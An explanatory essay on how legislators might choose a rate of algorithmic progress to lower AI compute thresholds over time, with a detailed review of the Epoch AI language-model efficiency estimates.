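# Which estimate of algorithmic progress should set the pace of a falling compute threshold

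## Compute thresholds and why they would have to fall

Some AI laws impose duties on a model or its developer only if training the model took more than a set amount of computation, called a *compute threshold*. A model here is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers. The software makes a prediction about a piece of data, measures the error, shifts the numbers slightly and moves on to the next piece. The threshold is an amount of *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations performed during training.

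Compute thresholds are measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Each operation is a calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that the computer stores in a kind of scientific notation. FLOP counts the total number of operations and is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, which measures speed in operations per second. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare this total to the distance a car has travelled. For example, a cluster of chips that performs 10^18 operations a second reaches 10^25 FLOP after ten million seconds, or about 116 days.

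Training compute appeals to lawmakers largely because it is available early. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) notes that a developer can calculate it before training starts, from the planned design and the amount of data, and that outsiders may be able to check the figure without seeing the design. Ten times the operations also cost about ten times as much, so a high threshold does not affect small firms and universities. Compute rises with capability too, though Heim concedes that this link is the most disputed part of the case. He therefore treats a threshold as a first filter, much as traffic law sorts vehicles by weight. Crossing it triggers a closer look, and tests of the model itself should determine what happens next.

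### The levels now in law

The European Union's *AI Act* sets the lower of the two best-known thresholds. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, and the presumption brings extra duties for models with systemic risk. Duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2, 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Amendments to the Act in July 2026 postponed other obligations but did not change these, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

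The higher level, 10^26, began as American federal policy. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. A newer order, Executive Order 14409, creates a category of "covered frontier models" under voluntary oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The National Security Agency will decide which models belong in it through a classified benchmarking process, and developers may not learn the precise thresholds until the agency has decided, as the law firm Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* warns. The federal government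 therefore has no public compute threshold to lower.

The 10^26 figure remains in state law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on September 29, 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model above 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning (further training by reward). Heim had recommended leaving out such later training, because developers offer fine-tuning to customers, who repeat it many times on the same underlying model. Because the bill includes it, a rate of decline measured only on the main training run may not suit the bill's threshold.

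Neither law lowers its threshold by a formula. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" in the light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". In April, Bertuzzi (2026), *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models looked set to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, for the first time by January 1, 2027, whether and how to change the definition. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page asked for public comments by June 1, 2026. The recommendations are not binding, because the Legislature must adopt any change, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. SB 1047, an earlier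 California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state body set the threshold itself. According to a California Assembly analysis, the threshold would have started at 10^26 operations, and a new Frontier Model Division would have set it from 2027.

### Algorithmic progress and the schedule formula

Heim reads the original thresholds as judgements about particular models. The European threshold reflects a view that systems like OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini should fall under the rules. The American threshold was set above every publicly known model of the time, on the view that none of them yet raised significant concern. Both use compute as a proxy for capability, which works only while a given amount of compute produces the same level of capability.

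*Algorithmic progress* is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability, whether better algorithms or better data cause it. Suppose a developer once needed 10^25 FLOP to train a model that could pass a certain examination. Better methods then halve the requirement to 5 x 10^24 FLOP, and later halve it again to 2.5 x 10^24. A threshold just under 10^25 FLOP covers the first model but not the later ones, though all of them pass the same examination.

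Cheaper chips lower the price of each operation, so more developers can reach a given threshold, but they do not change how many operations a capability requires. For this reason, Heim calls the AI Act's mention of hardware efficiency somewhat misplaced.

A threshold meant to keep catching the same capability would have to fall as fast as the requirement does. If the requirement halves at regular intervals, the schedule is:

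threshold(t) = starting threshold x 2^(-t/h)

Here t is the number of months since the schedule began, and h is the *halving time*, the number of months in which the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls by half. The threshold falls to half its starting value when t equals h, and to a quarter when t equals 2h. The *anchor rate* is the rate that a legislator writes into the formula.

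Researchers often report the same quantity as an *annual factor*, the number by which the required compute is divided each year. A year contains 12/h halving times, so the annual factor is 2^(12/h). Conversely, h is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the annual factor, so a requirement that falls 3x a year has a halving time of about 7.6 months. Four halving times that recur in the literature convert as follows.

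| Halving time | Halvings per year | Annual factor | Compute still needed after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 0.75 | 1.7x | 59% |
| 8.4 months | 1.43 | 2.7x | 37% |
| 4.5 months | 2.67 | 6.3x | 16% |
| 2 months | 6 | 64x | 1.6% |

The annual factor rises faster as the halving time gets shorter, because the halving time is in the denominator of an exponent. Shortening the halving time from 16 months to 8.4 raises the annual factor from about 1.7 to 2.7, while shortening it from 4.5 months to 2 raises the factor from about 6.3 to 64. An error of a month or two therefore matters far more for a fast estimate than for a slow one.

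### What a confidence interval covers

Researchers usually publish an estimated halving time with a 95% confidence interval, for example 10 months with an interval from 7 to 15. The 95% describes the procedure used to compute the interval. If the researchers repeatedly gathered fresh data of the same kind and computed an interval the same way each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. Many readers take it to mean a 95% chance that the true value lies between 7 and 15 months. The statistics don't support that conclusion, and it is badly misleading if something is wrong with the method.

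The interval mostly reflects which models happened to enter the data and how noisy their results were. It leaves out the chance that the team fitted the wrong kind of curve, or that the most efficient models are missing because their developers keep the details secret, as well as any gap between what the study measured and the capability that the law is about. A tight interval around the average rate of the past decade also gives no assurance that next year will be average. Two careful teams can publish narrow intervals that do not overlap without either having made an arithmetic mistake.

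Converting months to annual factors swaps the ends of the interval. The example's 10 months become 2.3x a year, the lower bound of 7 months becomes the upper bound of 3.3x, and the upper bound of 15 months becomes the lower bound of 1.7x. A drafter who takes an upper bound from one study and a lower bound from another should check which unit each study used.

### Early proposals to index the threshold

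While Executive Order 14110 was still in force, one early commentator proposed adjusting the US reporting threshold for efficiency. The proposal started from a finding by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. Epoch AI derived this figure from models' errors in predicting text. At that pace, a company with good methods could stay below 10^26 operations and still build the kind of model the order was meant to cover. Under the proposal, regulators would choose a worrying level of capability and estimate the compute needed to reach it with baseline methods, say 10^26 operations. Companies that used more compute than that would report, and so would companies that reached the same capability with less.

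The proposal did not include a formula. An eight-month halving time in the schedule above would lower the threshold from 10^26 operations to about 3.5 x 10^25 after one year. The commentator recognized the practical difficulties: someone has to predict how much compute each capability takes, the parties have to agree on a baseline, and the baseline becomes outdated once advanced methods are standard. One reader objected that complicated rules are harder to enforce, and that a threshold that only determines who must report should follow the most powerful models of the day, whatever their capability.

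That objection has political support. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pushing to raise the European threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Developers train with more compute each year, so a fixed threshold captures more and more models, and a law meant for only the few most advanced models would have to raise it. The case for a falling threshold depends on the law targeting a fixed level of capability.

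In a 2024 discussion, Heim accepts the arithmetic but argues that algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall, and that this limit applies if the goal is to keep regulating the same capability. A capability that is dangerous today may be less so in five years, once defences have improved or experiments have shown the risk to be small. The threshold could then fall more slowly than the compute needed for that capability, stay the same, or even rise. On this view, a measured halving time gives the fastest defensible anchor rate for the formula, and a legislator needs further reasons to adopt the full rate.

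He also considered *effective compute*, which is a model's actual training compute multiplied by how much more efficient its methods are than those of a reference model. In the example above, the model that needed 2.5 x 10^24 FLOP was four times as efficient as its predecessor, so its effective compute relative to that predecessor is 10^25 FLOP. Heim advised regulators against using the measure for now. It requires a choice of performance test, and technical tests may poorly represent what a model can do in practice. Techniques applied after the main training run can raise performance at little cost, which leaves it unclear when to measure. Regulators could not know a model's effective compute before training and might need access to proprietary details to check it. Publishing it could reveal a company's algorithmic advances to its rivals. Heim thought effective compute better suited to companies'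 internal safety policies, and recommended that governments keep thresholds in plain training compute and have agencies review them regularly.

A falling schedule avoids some of these objections. The formula applies one average rate to everybody, so developers still know in advance where the threshold will be and nobody has to disclose a trade secret. The drawback is that an unusually efficient developer can fall below the threshold while an inefficient one stays above it. Other objections still apply in full, because whoever estimated the rate had to choose a performance test and a time to measure. Heim also noted that only a few papers had estimated algorithmic progress, and that their results varied widely.

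Pistillo and colleagues also want every threshold to come with a mechanism for updating it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) adds that such mechanisms should be able to revise or replace the metric as well as its value. A formula can update only the value, and the update is only as good as the rate the formula uses.

Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) studies a stricter regime, in which states would prohibit training above a threshold and would have to lower it once dangerous models could be trained below it. The paper gives a range of 3x to 60x a year, which corresponds to halving times of about seven and a half months and two months. The sixteen-month figure in the table, which comes from image recognition, extends the range to below 2x. A threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP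 would fall to 5.9 x 10^24 after a year at the slowest of these rates and to about 1.7 x 10^23 at the fastest. Much of that gap exists because the researchers set out to measure different things, and averaging the figures would not remove it.

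## Deciding what the index should track

A threshold's purpose determines which measurement belongs in its formula, and even whether the threshold should fall. Suppose a law starts at 10^25 FLOP. If the threshold tracks the compute needed for a fixed capability, and that compute falls by an assumed 3x a year, it would be about 1.1 x 10^24 FLOP after two years. If the threshold is meant to cover only the few developers of *frontier* models, the most advanced of the day, it has to rise with their training compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites growth of about 4-5x a year in the training compute of frontier models over the past decade. At that pace the threshold would reach 1.6 to 2.5 x 10^26 FLOP after two years, more than 140 times the falling threshold.

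### Falling and rising thresholds

The argument for a falling threshold starts from the harm a model could do. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous if it took little compute to train, and the less compute it takes, the more people can train one. Barnett adds that governments can monitor large chip clusters far more easily than small ones. As the compute needed for a dangerous model shrinks, developers could train it on clusters that nobody monitors, and Barnett expects compute-based controls to become infeasible if a single consumer chip could ever train such a model. A falling threshold would therefore stop working at some point even if it fell at the correct rate.

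*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system for halting large training runs. An expert panel, rather than a formula, would lower the compute limit when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. The panel would rely on a broad set of capability tests and leave a substantial safety margin, because such tests are imprecise. It would not need to forecast the rate of algorithmic progress, but the limit would fall only after someone had trained the more efficient model.

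Supporters of a rising threshold mainly want to find dangerous capabilities that no model has yet shown. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published before GPT-5's release, predicts that such capabilities will appear first in the models trained with the most compute. It suggests setting the threshold between the compute of the current generation of models and that of the next. Developers would test every model that crosses it, and regulators would raise it again if the tests found nothing dangerous. Only companies that can already afford enormous training runs would then have to pay for the tests, which many startups could not afford.

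Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes the 10^26 level as meant to rise, so that it affects only a few frontier systems. Few companies can train at that scale, and each does so only once or twice a year, so compliance would cost them a small fraction of their development budget. The argument depends on compute remaining the main driver of progress, and Belfield concedes that significant algorithmic improvements would weaken it.

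The argument is persuasive largely because a fixed threshold would cover so many models. Kumar and Manning projected the total compute that developers would spend on AI, divided it among models of different sizes according to patterns from 2017 to 2023, and counted the models above each threshold. They forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26 (both are 90% intervals). A threshold set at one tenth of the largest training run to date would instead cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year. The totals include some models that the laws would not cover, such as those available only in China. Still, a falling threshold would cover even more models than a fixed one.

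Heim also considers a threshold that moves automatically with the largest model, and reads the European AI Act as pointing in that direction. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The article gives no date for the comparison, so the standard presumably moves with the frontier. On this reading, the European threshold should rise, and its formula would use the growth rate of the largest training runs rather than a rate of algorithmic progress. Like a falling schedule, such a rule can miss an unusually efficient developer, in this case one that builds a leading model with less than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Heim also warns that raising a threshold to spare smaller developers means accepting more risk.

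The two positions can be reconciled. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper training. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance requires less investment over time, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given investment produces better models over time, so the largest investors keep advancing and reach new capabilities first, with others following later. A falling threshold covers both groups, while a rising one covers only the first.

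Transformer leaves open what should happen once dangerous capabilities spread to smaller models. A law could let its threshold rise until tests find such a capability in a model, then set the threshold at that model's compute and lower it from there. It could also set two thresholds from the start. In both designs, only the falling part needs an anchor rate.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

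*Catch-up progress* is the rate at which the minimum compute needed to match an existing capability falls. *Frontier progress* is the gain in the best capability attainable at a given compute budget as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures catch-up progress by looking for models that match earlier capability scores with less training compute, and frontier progress by looking for gains in score at a fixed amount of compute. A threshold for a fixed capability should follow catch-up progress, because that is the rate at which models with the capability would fall below an unchanged compute threshold.

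Researchers often convert frontier progress into compute too, so they can compare it with catch-up progress. They ask how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. This multiple is called the *compute-equivalent gain*. Suppose an old method used 10^23 FLOP to train a model, and a new method matches that model with 2 x 10^22. The gain is fivefold, and both numbers come from real training runs. Now suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP with the new method and gets a much better model. If the fivefold advantage holds at every scale, the old method would need 5 x 10^25 FLOP to match it. If the old method makes poor use of extra compute, it might need 10^27, or might never match it. Nobody has run the old method at that scale, so the second gain depends on how it would have performed there.

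*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* notes that people often conflate the two comparisons, and that there is little reliable experimental evidence on how much they differ. The usual workaround is to fit a *scaling law*, a curve that relates compute to performance, and extend it beyond existing runs. Progress is then the improvement that growth in compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that algorithmic progress has so far favoured large training runs. In the example above, the advantage would then be greater at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^23, so a gain measured on the smaller model would understate the gain on the larger one.

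Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, try to specify the counterfactual in their definition of effective compute. They ask how much more efficient it was to train the leading models of 2018 than it would have been to scale up the 2012 models to the same capabilities. Scaling up can include more compute, correspondingly larger models, enough extra data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They first considered what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge amount of compute, but dropped the idea because nobody could observe the answer. Such a team might well have invented better methods.

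Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute, as they define it, grew 7.5 million times for the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied a 300,000-fold increase in actual compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency. The 25-fold figure is a catch-up measurement of how much less compute later models needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. They thought it was probably too low for the frontier, because AlexNet did what no earlier system had done, and a series that starts with AlexNet leaves out any compute it saved over older methods. They suggested that an older game-playing method could easily have needed a thousand times more compute to match AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go.

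Economists have also begun to use the term "effective compute" differently. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses it to mean the amount of AI research that models can do on a given stock of chips, measured in equivalent human researchers. This measure concerns running models and has no bearing on a training threshold.

Several factors speed up catch-up progress but do little for a frontier developer trying to build something new. The first success proves that a capability is possible, which encourages others to spend money on it. They can also use *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. Unpublished methods spread too, mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change companies, according to Pilz and colleagues.

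Catch-up progress is not always faster. Hernandez and Brown argue that efficiency may often improve more quickly before a capability first appears than afterwards, because the breakthrough that makes the capability possible can replace a method that needed an impractical amount of compute. A legislator therefore cannot derive one rate from the other by applying a fixed correction.

The difference between frontier progress and catch-up progress matters most for a law about a danger that no model yet poses. The compute needed for a dangerous capability falls at the rate of frontier progress until a model first reaches that capability, and at the rate of catch-up progress afterwards. A schedule written in advance would have to change its rate on a date nobody knows, which is a good reason to start the formula only when a model has demonstrated the capability.

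### Capability level, developer and compute count

Even a legislator who has settled on catch-up progress must choose a level of capability. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points to image-recognition data in which the halving time differs tenfold depending on the accuracy that researchers hold fixed. But Hernandez and Brown found similar halving times, 16 and 17 months, at two levels of accuracy. Researchers can fit one statistical model across all levels and report a single average, but this takes a lot of data and assumes that performance follows a particular curve. For a legal schedule, the best level is the one closest to the capability the legislator has in mind.

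The choice of metric matters as well as the level. Pilz and colleagues point out that a model's capabilities may emerge abruptly even as its measured error falls continuously. A steady halving of the compute needed to reach a given error rate is therefore weak evidence that the compute needed for, say, automated hacking falls just as steadily.

The next choice is whose efficiency to measure. The best laboratory needs the least compute to reach a given capability, a typical one needs more, and an outsider who relies on published methods probably needs more still. Pilz and colleagues attribute the gap partly to secrecy. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost no such details for GPT-4 in 2023. If the law is meant to cover every model with a given capability, the best laboratory's efficiency matters most, because that laboratory will be the first to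 reach the capability with less compute than the threshold. If the concern is that dangerous capabilities will spread to people with few resources, the efficiency of public methods matters more.

Which developer the index tracks may affect the threshold's starting level more than its rate of decline. Suppose the best laboratory always needs a quarter of the compute that public methods need. Both requirements then fall at the same rate, so a legislator who has only public data can use the public rate and start the threshold at a quarter of the level that public methods suggest. The rates differ only if the gap widens or narrows. Growing secrecy would tend to widen it, and a threshold based on the public rate would then fall too slowly to keep up with the best laboratory.

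The last choice is which compute to count, and the anchor rate and the threshold should use the same count. Most estimates cover the main training run. Hernandez and Brown, for example, counted only the final run of a finished design and left out the earlier experiments. Recital 111 of the AI Act and California's law both count fine-tuning, and Recital 111 also counts the generation of synthetic data (training material that a model produces). According to Heim in 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run, and rarely more than 14%. Yet improvements made after the main run could raise capabilities as much as a 5x to 20x increase in training compute would. An estimate based on models before fine-tuning misses those gains, while one based on finished models includes them but makes the requirement look lower than it would under the legal count if it leaves out the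 compute used to achieve them. Rules for distillation and for the compute a model uses while answering can also change the rate.

### Six tests for an anchor rate

A legislator can narrow the field of published estimates with six tests.

1. The estimate measures the right quantity, because a threshold for a fixed capability has to keep pace with catch-up progress.
2. It covers the right kind of model, because a trend among image classifiers may not hold for the general-purpose models that the European and Californian laws regulate.
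3. It holds at the compute scale of the threshold, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that measured progress depends strongly on the amount of compute.
4. Outsiders can reproduce it from public data, because companies and courts will want to check a number that creates legal duties.
5. It is recent, because developers may since have changed the methods that produced the earlier trend.
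6. It is stable under reasonable changes of method, because an analyst's arbitrary choice should not decide which developers the law covers.

Direct comparisons between models show most clearly why the index needs to be stable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that a careless user of its data could take a fivefold difference between two models released a month apart, assume that it repeats every month, and infer a 5^12-fold (roughly 244-million-fold) improvement per year.

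Some of the tests conflict. A more recent estimate can be harder to reproduce, because the developers of the newest models disclose the least. Public databases also lag behind new releases, and Kumar and Manning, writing in April 2025, left 2024 models out of their fit because the records were probably incomplete. A legislator can manage an ageing estimate by scheduling a review, and an unstable one by using a range of rates. Neither remedy helps if the estimate measures the wrong quantity or covers the wrong kind of model, so those two tests should come first.

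## The eight-month halving time from language-model loss

The early proposal to index the American threshold took its eight-month halving time from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, MIT and Northeastern University. They estimated how much less compute newer language models need to predict text as well as older ones. A halving every eight months means the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year. The estimate covers *pre-training*, the main run in which a model learns to predict text, but not *post-training*, which is everything developers do to the model after that run.

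### Perplexity and the 231 models

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Loss* is the average error of these predictions, so lower is better. The error at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next. It is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls. Many papers instead report *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 (a loss of about 3) is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

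Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers, and tested 25 models themselves. The scores come from three sets of test text, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which are both made from Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank. Models needed a perplexity score, a publication date, a parameter count and a known amount of training data to be included, and about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 qualified. Papers often present several variants of one design, which are not independent evidence, so the main fit uses at most three models per paper. This limit excluded about 50 of these models.

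About 80% of the models with known training compute used between 4 x 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Even the top of that range is a thousandth of the European threshold.

### A scaling law that includes the date

The team started from a scaling law that researchers at DeepMind published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of *parameters* (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. The exponents α and β determine how fast these terms shrink, and A and B are constants.

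Nothing in this equation depends on the date, so it describes models built with one set of methods. To allow for better methods, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with *effective* quantities that grow exponentially with the publication year Y, counted from a reference year Y0:

effective N = N x e^(a(Y - Y0))

effective D = D x e^(b(Y - Y0))

If b is 0.9, for example, each token of training data does as much a year later as e^0.9, or about 2.5, tokens did before. Putting the effective quantities into the scaling law gives the equation that the team fitted to its data:

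L = E + (A/N^α) x e^(-α_year(Y - Y0)) + (B/D^β) x e^(-β_year(Y - Y0))

β_year measures how fast the data term falls with time when the amount of data stays the same, and β measures how fast it falls as the data grow. Dividing the first by the second converts a year of progress into the growth in data that would have had the same effect, so b = β_year/β. Likewise, a = α_year/α. An error in β therefore distorts b as much as an error in β_year does. If the fitted β is half its true value, progress appears twice as fast.

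Training compute is roughly 6 x N x D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective N and effective D. Doubling times are inversely proportional to growth rates, which gives three formulas:

T_N = ln 2 x α/α_year

T_D = ln 2 x β/β_year

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

T_N, T_D and T_C are the doubling times of effective parameters, effective data and effective compute. When effective compute doubles, the actual compute needed for a given loss halves, so T_C is the halving time h in the schedule formula.

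The paper's rounded estimates are 0.068 for α and 0.004 for α_year, so effective parameters double every 11.8 years. The estimates for β and β_year are 0.040 and 0.036, so effective data double every 0.77 years, or about nine months. The reciprocals of these doubling times, 0.085 and 1.298, add up to 1.383 doublings of effective compute a year. T_C is the reciprocal of that sum, 0.72 years, or 8.7 months.

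The published figure of 8.4 months is the median of many fits. The team used *bootstrapping*, which meant drawing random samples from its list of models, with some models appearing more than once and others not at all, and refitting the equation to each sample. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval.

In the worked example, nearly all the progress comes from data. That split is unreliable because the intervals for α_year and β_year each include zero. Samples that give a high value for one tend to give a low value for the other, so the combined rate varies much less than its parts. A legislator can use the combined rate, but this fit does not justify separate rules for data and model size.

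### Results across specifications and periods

The team compared about 90 *specifications*, or versions of the equation. Some gave each test set its own exponents, for example, and others let the exponents change over time. To rank them, the team left out one model at a time, fitted the equation to the rest and checked how well it predicted the missing score. The specification they preferred sets E to zero, because the data are too noisy to estimate it, and gives each test set its own A and B. It predicted about as well as the top-ranked one with two fewer parameters, and it gives a single rate for all three test sets.

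The preferred specification gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. Pooling the ten best specifications gives 7.8 months, with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6. The two estimates are close, but the pooled interval is wider because it includes uncertainty about the right equation as well as noise in the data. A halving time of 1.5 months would mean that the compute needed to reach a given loss falls 256-fold in a year. Ho and colleagues advise scepticism about such extremely fast values and say they report them for transparency.

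A formula with one constant rate also assumes that progress has been steady. To test this, the team let the rate differ before and after a chosen year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. The median halving time was shorter after every cutoff, but usually only slightly, and the difference was pronounced only for 2017. The team found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but said it had too little data to detect a weaker one. The result is therefore compatible with either a constant anchor rate or a moderate acceleration.

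The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, also appeared in 2017. The team estimated its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2x (interval 3.3x to 45.7x). On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of all the algorithmic progress in their series, or nearly two years' worth. An average that includes such a jump may be a poor forecast for a period without one.

A separate fit used only the models that are not transformers, mostly older recurrent networks, which halved the data. The central estimate of the halving time was 8.8 months, but the interval ran from -30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that the compute requirement rose over time. A halving time of zero would mean infinitely fast progress, while no progress would mean an infinitely long halving time. Because the fits gave both positive and negative halving times, they cannot exclude the possibility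 of no progress, so the subset neither confirms nor contradicts the main result.

In the full data, the team attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and data sets and 5% to 40% to algorithms. The algorithmic share is small because developers increased their actual compute even faster than algorithms improved, doubling it about every six months, so the small share does not imply that algorithmic progress was slow.

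### The revised paper and the interval of 1.5x to 64x

The paper first appeared in March 2024, and a revised version followed later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Both abstracts give a halving time of about eight months, but the detailed results differ.

| Version | Specifications | Halving time | Interval | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Preferred | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months (95%) | 2.7x (1.8x to 6.3x) |
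| March 2024 | Ten best | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 months (95%) | 2.9x (1.6x to 256x) |
| NeurIPS | Preferred | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 months (90%) | 3.9x (2.1x to 12x) |
| NeurIPS | All those compared | 7.5 months | 1.7 to 22.5 months (90%) | 3.0x (1.4x to 133x) |

One chart in the revision swaps the labels of the two medians, so citations should use the figures from the text. The text calls the last interval a 95% interval in one place, but the abstract and an appendix treat it as a 90% interval.

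*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter Ho wrote for Epoch AI in February 2026, gives a central estimate of 3x a year and a wider range of 1.5x to 64x. Ho says in a note that Parker Whitfill, an economist who had criticised the study, found a bug in its code. According to Ho, fixing the bug "didn't change the numbers very much", and the range widened because the team recalculated it with updated data.

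Annual factors of 1.5x to 64x correspond to halving times of about 20.5 months to 2 months. The abstract of the NeurIPS version by Ho and colleagues gives around 2 to 22 months. A halving time of 22 months is an annual factor of 1.46x, which rounds to 1.5x, so the two are almost certainly the same interval. Much of the widening between the two abstracts comes from the first reporting the interval for the preferred specification, rounded to 5 to 14 months, and the second reporting the interval across specifications. Compared like for like, the interval changed less, from 1.5 to 17.6 months to 1.7 to 22.5 months. The wider interval is better for a legislator, who has no independent reason to trust one version of the equation over the others.

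### The 22,000-fold gain that nobody observed

Ho and colleagues extrapolated their halving time to calculate that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 improved performance as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Over nine years, that is about 3.0x a year. The period starts in 2014 because the earliest model in the data with known training compute was published that year. Later writers sometimes mistakenly apply the same total to 2012–2023, the period of the whole data set, which lowers the rate to about 2.5x a year.

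No comparison in the data set shows a gain of 22,000x, or even 10,000x. Such a comparison would need an old model trained on a vast amount of compute. If a 2023 model reached some level of loss with 10^21 FLOP, a 2014 model would have needed 2.2 x 10^25 FLOP to match it. That is more than twice the European threshold, and nobody trained at that scale in 2014. The lack of a direct comparison does not refute the estimate, but it means the 22,000x total depends entirely on the fitted curve.

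The team also tried a more direct method, which was to take an older language model, find later models with about the same loss and draw a line through the compute each had used. In the first version of the paper, this gave halving times of 5.9 months for the performance of GPT-2, 6.9 months for Gopher and 14.9 months for Megatron-LM. The revision reports only two such comparisons, at 11.7 and 16.6 months, both slower than the slow end of the preferred specification's revised interval. The team preferred the statistical fit because few later models qualify for each direct comparison and the result depends on the chosen level of loss. Still, the direct comparisons give some reason to doubt the faster end of the range.

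The curve also assumes that a better method saves the same multiple of compute at every scale. Some methods help large models more than small ones, and others lose their advantage as models grow. Versions of the equation with exponents that change over time fitted the data almost as well as the preferred one, so the data cannot show whether the assumption holds. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues from later experiments that the eight-month figure is mostly an artifact of this assumption. Ho and colleagues caution that their work is not compelling evidence that modern methods would let extremely small models match much larger ones. A schedule that ran at their rate for nine years would depend on something close to that, since it would lower a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to about 4.5 x 10^20.

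### Problems in the data

Compute grew while algorithms improved, so their effects are hard to tell apart. Suppose every model published in 2020 used ten times as much compute as the models of 2018, and loss fell. More compute, better methods, or any mixture of the two could explain the whole improvement. An equation can separate the two effects only if the data include exceptions, such as small models published late or large ones published early. If there are too few exceptions, a wide range of answers will fit about equally well.

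The study also cannot separate better algorithms from better data. This mostly doesn't matter for a compute threshold, because cleaner or more informative text also reduces the compute a developer needs. It is a problem when new training data improve the score only because they resemble the test. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training set, while keeping its size fixed, cut perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 8.27 to 5.59. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10%, so this change in data alone would look like almost four years of progress.

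The team thinks the effect on their estimate is limited. Many early models trained only on the benchmark's own training text, which is even closer to the test. A few models, such as GPT-2, are the most likely to distort the trend because they trained on large collections of web text before developers commonly included Wikipedia. Their scores understate their general ability, so later models trained on Wikipedia appear to have improved more than they did.

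Inconsistent testing adds further error. Switching from whole words to pieces of words can lower perplexity by about 30% without any other change to the model, and cleaning up the test text differently can change it by about 10%. Newer models can also use more of the preceding text when they predict a token. The team roughly estimated that the yearly reduction in loss from longer context was 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. Longer context is arguably an algorithmic advance, but if researchers merely adopted more favourable tests over time, the measured rate of progress would be too fast.

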